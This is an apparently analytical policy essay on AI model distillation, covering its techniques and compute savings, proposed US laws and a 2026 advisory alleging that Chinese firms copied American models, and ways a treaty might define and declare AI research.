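Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A long reinforcement learning run can take 100,000 chip-hours, but once one laboratory has completed it, others can use distillation to reproduce much of the result with a small fraction of that computing time. Laboratories routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap versions. The US government also accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, and most recent attempts at a legal definition have come from that dispute.

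### Learning from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use a loss that comes down to

L = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p(a) is the teacher's probability that a comes next, and q(a) is the student's. (Their full version has a temperature setting that flattens or sharpens both sets of probabilities, but a neutral setting produced the best students.)

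Suppose a training text contains "The soup was too salty", and the student has to predict the last word from a vocabulary of only three words. The last two columns of the table show each word's target probability minus the student's current probability, which is how strongly one training step pushes that word's score up or down.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from ordinary training | Push from distillation |
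|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| salty | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Ordinary training treats "salty" as the only right answer and makes "hot" less likely, although "hot" is the most common way to finish the sentence. The teacher's probabilities correct this in a single step. The distillation loss here is 1.18, and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

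A developer can also train the student on answers the teacher has written. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that this uses a sampled version of the same loss. If the teacher finishes the sentence many times, about 60 per cent of its answers will contain "hot", and the student learns the probability from that frequency.

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates its own outputs and the teacher model scores every token, so training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

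These methods need different kinds of access to the teacher. Anyone with a customer account can collect written answers. Matching probabilities or scoring individual tokens requires the teacher's token probabilities, which the owner of a closed model usually withholds or supplies only in part, so developers mostly do this with their own models or open-weight ones. A customer can still ask a closed model to mark the student's attempts out of ten and use the marks as rewards, which would be both distillation and reinforcement learning.

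### Results from R1 and *s1*

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, but that model scored only 47.0 per cent. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 per cent.

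If R1's answers averaged 5,000 tokens and the 32-billion-parameter student saw each one twice, the usual formula gives:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

On Denain and Wu's assumptions, that is about 1,200 to 2,900 chip-hours, or $1,800 to $8,600. R1 took 147,000 chip-hours.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used far less data in *s1* (2025). They collected 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and the student solved 15. The test is small, and the student must have acquired most of the ability in its earlier training, since a thousand examples can hardly teach a model mathematics from scratch. Still, about $10 to $21 of chip time nearly doubled the score, and no plausible compute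 threshold would catch a run that small.

### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, to find out when distillation beats ordinary pretraining. It does so only when the student's training compute is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and when the teacher already exists or has other uses. These conditions most favour a company that distils a rival's model, because the rival has already paid to train the teacher.

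Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher model beyond a certain point made the student model worse, because the student could no longer imitate the teacher.

*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares on-policy distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each generated token, GRPO takes 10 operations per student parameter, and distillation adds 2 per teacher parameter. With a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, distillation uses 40 per cent more compute per token, which the teacher's corrections have to justify.

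Distillation from outside teachers usually did not outperform reinforcement learning. On a programming test, reinforcement learning reached 46.4 per cent after 6 × 10^17 FLOP. The student of an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7 per cent, and that of a 32-billion-parameter teacher at 28.7 per cent after more than a hundred times as much compute. Outside teachers produced better results only in mathematics, when the student made one attempt per question instead of eight.

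This doesn't contradict DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek trained its student models on complete solutions from a much stronger model and compared final scores. Liu and colleagues had the teacher correct the students' own attempts and compared scores at equal compute.

Liu and colleagues got much better results when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the student then matched its teacher with a fiftieth of the compute that reinforcement learning had needed. This is pointless for a single subject, since the developer already has the trained copy, but a developer can train one copy on mathematics and another on programming, then distil both into one model. The distillation added only 5.2 per cent to the compute used to train the two copies, and the whole process used 42 per cent less compute than reinforcement learning on both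 subjects together. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both combine specialists in this way, so distillation is now a step in building large models as well as a way of shrinking them.

Distillation is also becoming harder to separate from reinforcement learning. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a method that combines the two. After an initial stage, its steps ran faster than those of plain reinforcement learning because the student learned the teacher's shorter style of reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that students of outside teachers instead wrote longer and longer answers.

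### Definitions in law and in contracts

New York drafted a definition of distillation itself but later dropped it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The smaller model counted as a frontier model if the larger one did and the smaller model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

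That wording would have caused problems. A customer of a closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters it has, so can't tell whether it is larger than the student. The definition also leaves out specialist models that a developer merges into one of the same size. The Act counted only the cost of the final training run, but when a student began as someone else's finished model, officials could have disagreed about which run was the final one. If they had counted only the distillation, the cost of each of DeepSeek's students would have been far below $5 million.

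The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it, and *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, confirms that the distillation provision is gone. A student model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds the general compute threshold.

AI companies define forbidden distillation by its commercial purpose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build competitors, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The same fine-tuning run could therefore be acceptable at a hospital but breach the terms at a start-up that sells a chatbot.

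Two bills in Congress treat such breaches as a national security matter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), in the text as introduced, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The extraction must also get around access restrictions, use fraudulent credentials, or violate terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular abilities, or the coordinated use of many accounts. The bill excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, which it calls a legitimate research method.

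The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* has nearly the same definition, but it requires sanctions unless the president waives them, while the House bill only permits them. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a third proposal, from October.

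Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but thinks its definition is too broad. The definition relies on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid much that is harmless. She would have it require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect academic research and security testing. Her version would be easier to apply, because an official can look for false accounts without interpreting a contract.

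### The September 2026 advisory

The main official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), in which the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also allege that the companies used resellers and proxy services to get around regional restrictions. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the targeting and the breach of terms.

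Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said that three of the companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. The alleged volume is enough to matter for distillation. By comparison, DeepSeek's student models learned from roughly 4 billion tokens if R1's answers averaged 5,000 tokens each. The fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked like ordinary customers.

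Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with public release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 and V3 were out by January 2025, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 weren't released until that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, though that wouldn't explain the mid-2025 end date. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI published that model with open weights, and training on its outputs would not be an attack under either bill. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they show how easily an official list of teacher models can contain errors.

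China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard, according to Reuters. The dispute is therefore about access, since both governments accept the technique as normal.

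Accounts also differ on how much of China's progress is due to distillation. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, and an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

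The technical evidence best fits the view that distillation is one factor among several. Cheap distillation can clearly transfer a lot of reasoning ability to a model with a good foundation, but it doesn't supply that foundation. Moonshot still had to pretrain Kimi K2 itself. Nobody outside the companies can run the decisive experiment of retraining the same models without the American outputs.

### Copying as a breach of access terms

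Suppose two laboratories fine-tune the same student model on the same billion tokens from a closed model, but one has a licence from the owner and the other used false accounts. Both do the same scientific work when they choose questions, discard bad answers and train the student. They differ only in how they got the text, so unauthorised copying is better understood as a way of obtaining research material, in breach of the owner's terms, than as a kind of research. Similarly, a state that smuggles parts for a centrifuge project has a research project to declare and a separate customs offence to answer for.

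A treaty category for "unauthorised distillation" would also work badly for declarations. A government would have to report its own companies' misconduct, which few would do. A project's status would depend on a contract, and the model's owner could change that status at any time by rewriting the contract or selling the laboratory a licence. Officials in Beijing and Washington would also read the same contract differently.

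The treaty could instead cover distillation whether or not it was done with permission, and leave any breach to courts and sanctions. A company in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its models would still come close to admitting a breach if it named Claude as a teacher. Declaring only the type of teacher would be less incriminating but also less informative.

### A definition based on the teacher

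Since the student's training can cost almost nothing, the obvious alternative is to make the duty depend on the teacher. An illustrative clause might read:

> Each Party shall declare every project on its territory in which a developer trains a language model (the student) on more than 1 billion tokens of output from other models (the teachers) whose pretraining used more than 10^24 FLOP. Output means text that a teacher wrote, text for which it supplied probabilities, and attempts by the student that it scored. It excludes text that the developer collected from public web pages, unless the developer or its affiliates arranged the publication. The declaration shall state the developer, location, dates, student, number of tokens in each subject, and whether each teacher is the developer's own, an open-weight model or another company's closed model. The duty applies whether or not the teacher's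 owner consents.

The clause uses the teacher's compute and the volume of output. A third possible condition is that the teacher belongs to someone else.

| Project | Teacher above 10^24 FLOP | Someone else's teacher | Over 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory distils its frontier model into a phone version | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up has Kimi K2 write practice invoices | Yes | Yes | Depends on the project |
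| Developer pretrains on pages from the public web | Often unknown | Mostly | Nobody can count them |
| *s1* | Not public | Yes | No |
| Company copies a closed model through false accounts | Very likely | Yes | Yes |

A clause on distillation would also cover much *model compression*. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits is not distillation, but many developers also train their small models on a large model's outputs, which is. Busbridge and colleagues name Google's Gemma and Gemini families among those that have gained from distillation in pretraining. Every such phone or laptop model would need an entry, and the treaty body would learn little from most of them because it would already know about the teacher from the pretraining clause. Requiring that the teacher belong to someone else would remove these entries, but it would also exclude the merging of specialists in DeepSeek-V4 and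 Kimi K3, which is much closer to the frontier.

The volume condition is weak because synthetic data is quick to generate. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so generating a billion tokens takes about 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP. A university's 16 H100s could do that in 6 to 23 hours at the 5 to 20 per cent of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. *MENTOR* (2025), a study of models that learn to use software tools, collected the teacher's examples in roughly an hour on eight H100s. Any group that works with open-weight models could soon have to file declarations. Raising the limit to 100 billion tokens would exempt most of these groups, and also projects like DeepSeek's distillation of R1.

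*Web text* can contain another model's outputs, so a developer may distill that model without knowing it. DeepSeek acknowledged in its account of R1 that some pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately included such data in the final phase of pretraining. No developer could count those tokens reliably, so the clause leaves out public pages, much as the EU guidelines do. This creates a loophole, since a company could train on outputs that an unconnected group had collected and posted online.

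The teacher's compute may be a poor guide to how important a case of distillation is. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a student learned far more efficiently from a trained copy of itself than from a model eight times its size. A rule based on the teacher's compute would also be hard to apply when one distilled model teaches another. If a start-up distils Kimi K3, and Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's outputs, as the US agencies allege, the start-up can name only K3 as its teacher.

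A separate duty to declare distillation would therefore cover much ordinary work and still miss *s1*. It would be simpler to add a line to the pretraining and reinforcement learning declarations, asking for the type of each teacher model and roughly how many tokens the developer knowingly took from it. Moonshot would then have had to declare the GPT-4o outputs that the agencies say it used for Kimi K2, whose pretraining was above the 10^24 threshold. DeepSeek's small student models would remain undeclared, because distilling each one took little compute and other companies had done the pretraining.

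## Draft treaty text covering AI research as a whole

A treaty that lists kinds of AI research, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, will miss any research that isn't on the list. The alternative is to define worrying AI research in general terms and let an agency settle the details. MIRI has tried this twice, both times in Article VIII of a draft treaty. The first version accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues published a revised version that November.

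Both versions go further than requiring a declaration. They divide restricted research into controlled work, which governments monitor and open to an agency's review, and prohibited work. The controlled category is closer to a declaration, but neither version specifies which research belongs in it.

### Changes between the two drafts

| Subject | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Research that meets any of five conditions | Only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
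| Training methods | Any improvement in capabilities, or in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI | Improvements that would "significantly" raise general-purpose models' capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically" cut the compute it needs |
| Training across sites | All distributed or decentralised methods, and methods for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence development outside monitored facilities, or that aim to evade the compute limits |
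| Paradigms beyond machine learning | All research | Only research that passes the general test |
| AI chips | Better fabrication, and faster or more efficient designs | The same |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt unless they advance general abilities towards superintelligence |

The book draft covers a very wide range of work. A student who writes a chess program with hand-coded rules is doing restricted research, because the program uses a paradigm other than machine learning. An engineer whose new architecture makes models 1 per cent cheaper to run is also doing restricted research.

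The November draft exempts the student. It still covers other paradigms that might lead to superintelligence, because a treaty limited to machine learning could push researchers to invent an alternative, perhaps one that needs far less compute. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI, connectomics (the mapping of connections between neurons), fast genetic algorithms and older AI built on hand-written rules.

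The revision made the article narrower but less precise. The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, defines "methods used to create frontier models" by listing architectures, optimizers, tokenizers, data curation and generation, ways of spreading training over many chips, and training algorithms. The definition excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a trained model's parameters. A researcher could check most projects against that list in a few minutes. The November draft still contains the definition, but its Article VIII no longer uses it and relies instead on "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically", without numerical thresholds for any of them.

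The book draft's five conditions were a closed list, like the IAEA's seven nuclear processes. The November draft says only that restricted research "includes" four kinds, so an official could argue that a project outside all four is restricted too.

Its commentary adds to the confusion. Scher and colleagues write there that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train, including better algorithms for running finished models. That is close to the scope of the book draft, but the article itself covers only large improvements to training methods.

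### Three difficult projects

Paragraph 1 of the November article exempts work on a specific application unless it advances general abilities "toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Paragraph 2 permits and encourages application-specific research that doesn't advance general abilities at all. Work that makes a model slightly better at reasoning but leaves it far from superintelligence is therefore exempt under paragraph 1 but outside the research that paragraph 2 permits. For example, a hospital's researchers might train an open-weight language model on case histories to suggest diagnoses, and find that it also gets better at logic puzzles and contract law. They couldn't know this until they had trained and tested the model. The article's examples of specific applications don't help much, since one of them is "scientific discovery", and a model that could make discoveries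 in any science would be very general.

Interpretability research, which studies how a trained model works inside, can begin as unrestricted work and produce a restricted result. A university team looking for the part of a small model that stores facts might notice that another part does almost nothing, replace it, and find that the new model needs a third less compute to train. The new architecture may be restricted, depending on whether a saving of a third counts as dramatic. For such cases, Article IX has governments set up secure channels for reporting inadvertent discoveries. A declaration treaty could do the same and give states a few weeks to report a project that has changed. Reporting would still depend on the team recognising what it had found, and few people in 2017 would have reported the transformer.

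A new optimizer for language models has a much more obvious purpose, yet the November text gives no clear answer here either. Suppose it cuts training compute by a factor of 1.3, which hardly anyone would call dramatic. Four such improvements, if their gains combined fully, would cut compute by a factor of

1.3^4 ≈ 2.9

This is nearly the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues give as their first reason for restricting research. They also worry about occasional leaps such as the transformer, which they credit with a 7.2-fold saving. The word "dramatically" would cover those leaps but exempt each of the small steps that make up the steady progress.

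### Wording for a declaration

The adverbs make sense in a prohibition, since Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison, and nobody should go to prison over a trivial improvement. A declaration doesn't need them, because reporting a minor optimizer only means filling in a line on a form. The treaty should also require a statement of what each project is meant to achieve, since nobody knows the results at the start.

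A declaration clause could therefore cover research intended to improve any method on the Article II list, when the method is for training general-purpose models. Under this clause, the optimizer would be declarable but the hospital's project would not. The interpretability study would become declarable once the team started developing its new architecture.

Most officials could apply that wording, but it would cover an enormous amount of work. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and improving such methods is ordinary work for those people. The clause needs another condition to narrow it, but it is hard to find one that doesn't exclude small but important experiments.

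MIRI's own plan, as described in May 2026, begins with something close to a declaration. The United States and China would each track domestic AI hardware and research and share limited information. Later they would exchange details of their most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs. In the November version, the exchange is annual and confidential and leaves out model weights and algorithms. MIRI doesn't say which research the two countries would track in the first stage, although they would need a definition by then.

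### The Research Controls division

Both drafts leave the open questions to a Research Controls division with a representative from every member state. The division would answer researchers' questions, classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited, and change the definitions. This is far more power than the IAEA has over research declarations. The IAEA can advise a state on whether a project counts as reprocessing, but it can't add an eighth process to the list by itself.

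In both drafts, the agency's head can make 30-day emergency changes to the boundary of restricted research, just as for the compute thresholds. The drafts differ on who makes the final decision. In the book draft, keeping a change requires a majority vote of a 15-member council. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto a change.

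The November draft also has a procedural gap. The book draft lists Article VIII among the articles whose technical definitions the agency's head can propose to change, but the November draft leaves it off the list. This is probably a mistake, because Article VIII still lets the division modify its categories by the usual process. Read literally, though, the November draft spells out only the emergency process for changing those categories.

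A division like this can settle individual cases, and over time its answers would become as useful as the IAEA's worked examples. But it postpones the main decision, so a state signs without knowing what it will have to monitor or forbid. The hardest early disputes will probably concern projects that Washington or Beijing cares about, and either government could then block the answer.

Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The Act made information on certain subjects secret by default and let a commission release whatever it judged harmless. The commission started from physical things, atomic weapons and fissionable material, and only had to decide on exceptions, whereas the Research Controls division would start from progress towards a machine that hasn't been built.

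The November draft contains a more practical device, a whitelist of approved techniques. Training runs above the draft's monitoring threshold could use only these techniques, and inspectors would check the training code against the list. A list of known methods is easier to write than a definition of dangerous ones, and nobody has to judge whether an improvement is significant. A declaration treaty could instead require developers to name any unlisted technique they use in a large run. Nearly every large run includes something new, so the agency would still have to say how much a technique must differ from a listed one to count as a different technique. Scher and colleagues haven't supplied the list.

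### Criticism and unfinished work

People were asking for a workable definition before MIRI published either draft. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) raised the problem of defining AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability in every field) or the attempt to create it. The post also points out that a clearer policy would help people who want to do other AI research, who could then build a recognised place for their work and would have less reason to oppose the rules.

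*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, written by a lawyer, objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. A rule that depends on the final outcome can't apply until it is too late, so the lawyer wants clear thresholds for earlier steps, as in nuclear treaties. The objection applies to part of MIRI's text, because Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and the November version of Article VIII judges research by its progress towards superintelligence. For training runs, MIRI avoids the problem by setting compute limits and presuming that anyone who breaks them without permission is trying to build superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also makes a compute limit its main provision. No numerical limit works as well for research, because a method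 tested on a few chips can matter a great deal.

The drafters know that Article VIII is unfinished. In an online discussion of the November draft, a reader asked for a category that would capture most AGI research and still be politically acceptable. A drafter replied that the team had no good answers about the article's details and would quite likely spend a couple of months on them next.

The reader had suggested requiring researchers to name a specific task for each project, such as predicting protein interactions, and rejecting anything as broad as predicting text. Officials could apply this rule easily, and it would exempt the hospital. But the optimizer has no specific task, and neither does much basic research in machine learning. The reader had also suggested covering any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field, but nobody can know whether it will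 until they try.

In MIRI's next paper on the subject, from June 2026, Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify restrictions on research but left the choice of what to restrict outside the paper's scope. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he had called verification one of the weak points in the plan.

But the two questions are hard to separate. Scher expects that monitoring software could not easily recognise most realistic kinds of restricted research from chip activity, and that a treaty might struggle to define an improvement in training data. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may produce it, or the subjects it covers. In another of his examples, an automated code reviewer flags restricted research because the code contains a "novel training algorithm". This test is nearly the same as the book draft's, but without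 the qualifying adverb.

### Training across separate sites

Both drafts single out research on training one model across separate sites. Large training runs usually take place in one data centre because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Researchers are trying to reduce that exchange so that chips in different places can work together. Companies may want this when a model is too large to train at one site, and universities may want to pool their machines. Treaty drafters worry about this research because inspectors can find one large cluster more easily than many small ones.

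The book draft covers all "distributed or decentralized" methods. Engineers use "distributed training" for almost any run on more than one chip, even inside a single building, so two officials could read the draft's phrase very differently. The draft would also cover hospitals that train a shared diagnostic model without exchanging patient records. The November draft excludes the hospitals with a test of whether a method would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, but applying that test requires another guess about the future. The November draft also names methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits, but few laboratories would describe their own work that way.

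A declaration could instead cover research on training one general-purpose language model with chips at two or more sites, whatever the size of the experiment. It should treat simulated separate sites the same as real ones, as the IAEA's guidelines do for simulations of nuclear processes. A project's own description would normally show whether the research is covered. The treaty would need its own definition of a site, because MIRI's drafts count chips as one cluster whenever they work on a task together, even if they are on different continents. Setting a minimum distance between buildings would be enough to define separate sites.

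This category is much clearer than "research towards superintelligence", and it includes work that a compute threshold would miss. But it may not stay narrow. If frontier companies start training most of their models across several data centres, most declarations in this category will be for runs that they already have to declare under a pretraining clause.

### Research done by AI systems

Other proposals depend on whether people or AI systems do the research. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests that the United States open the world's chip supply to China on equal terms if China agrees to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Such a deal would have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them.

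Company safety frameworks set thresholds of this kind for models. The version Anthropic published in May 2025, for example, set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A declaration has to describe what a project is doing rather than what a model could do.

A rule based on the share of code written by AI is no longer useful, because AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The rule would cover nearly everything they do, along with a good deal of university research. A much narrower rule would cover only projects that AI systems carry out alone, from the question to the result. Scher wrote in June 2026 that people were still important to research at frontier companies, so for now this rule would leave out much of what those companies do.

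A more workable rule could cover any project in which a language-model agent chooses and starts training experiments on general-purpose models without a person approving each one, once the experiments use more than a set number of chip-hours between human reviews. The laboratory's scheduling system could log both the approvals and the hours. The rule has to specify language-model agents because ordinary software has long been able to choose settings for training runs. Its weakness is that an employee could approve 200 experiments every morning without reading them, and the log would not show whether anyone had considered each one.

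Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The category would then include almost everything at a frontier laboratory, so it would no longer distinguish between projects. The level of human approval would be more useful as a question on the declaration form than as the condition for filing one. States might accept fairly detailed questions about it, since Scher thinks closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

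### Declaring organisations and programmes

A treaty can avoid many of these disputes by first identifying the organisations and then determining what they are working on. Scher proposes that organisations likely to carry out important restricted research, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, should declare themselves to the authorities and accept monitoring.

Scher and colleagues' estimates of how many people could be involved show why this is attractive:

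| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget | Under 150 |
| Researchers at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the most relevant hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

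The figure of 5,000 is rough. It starts from the published contributor lists for six models, which range from 168 names for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and add up to 2,708. Scher and colleagues then almost doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail. Contributor lists may also include people who aren't researchers. But even if the true number is 10,000, most of these researchers work for a few companies that governments could easily identify.

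An illustrative clause might read:

> Each Party shall declare every organisation on its territory that, together with its affiliates, used more than 10^25 FLOP in the previous calendar year to train models that generate text or computer code. For each organisation, the Party shall list the research programmes intended to improve the design, training data or training methods of such models. Each entry shall state the programme's location, its subjects (chosen from the treaty body's published list), its approximate number of staff, its share of the organisation's research compute, and the share of its experiments that AI systems start without a person's approval. Entries need not describe individual experiments or results. The Party shall update the list of programmes every year.

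This clause doesn't require anyone to decide whether a 1.3-fold saving is dramatic. If a declared company's optimizer team found the saving, the team's programme is already on the list. The hospital and the university have nothing to file unless they also train models on a very large scale. The entries are about as detailed as those the IAEA asks for, and would reveal less than a list of experiments.

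Scher also considers a stricter arrangement, in which these organisations would register their research plans in advance for review. He thinks automation could make this quick but concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict. A yearly list of programmes doesn't require anyone to predict them.

The clause depends on companies dividing their work sensibly. One company might list 40 programmes while another lists a single programme called "model research" with 900 staff. The treaty body could reduce the problem by capping the size of each entry, though companies would no doubt dispute the cap.

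It also leaves out most academics and hobbyists, though the treaty body can read what they publish. New companies are a more serious gap, because a start-up founded by people who have just left a frontier laboratory may have rare expertise and good secrecy before it has much compute. The treaty could let states add such companies voluntarily, but a government would have little reason to draw attention to a promising one.

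A threshold based on the number of researchers would cover some of these start-ups, but it would soon stop working. Scher argues that once AI systems are good enough at research, a project will still need compute but not human experts. Ten people could then run a programme that now takes several hundred, so the clause uses FLOP to determine who must file, and filers report staff numbers only for information.
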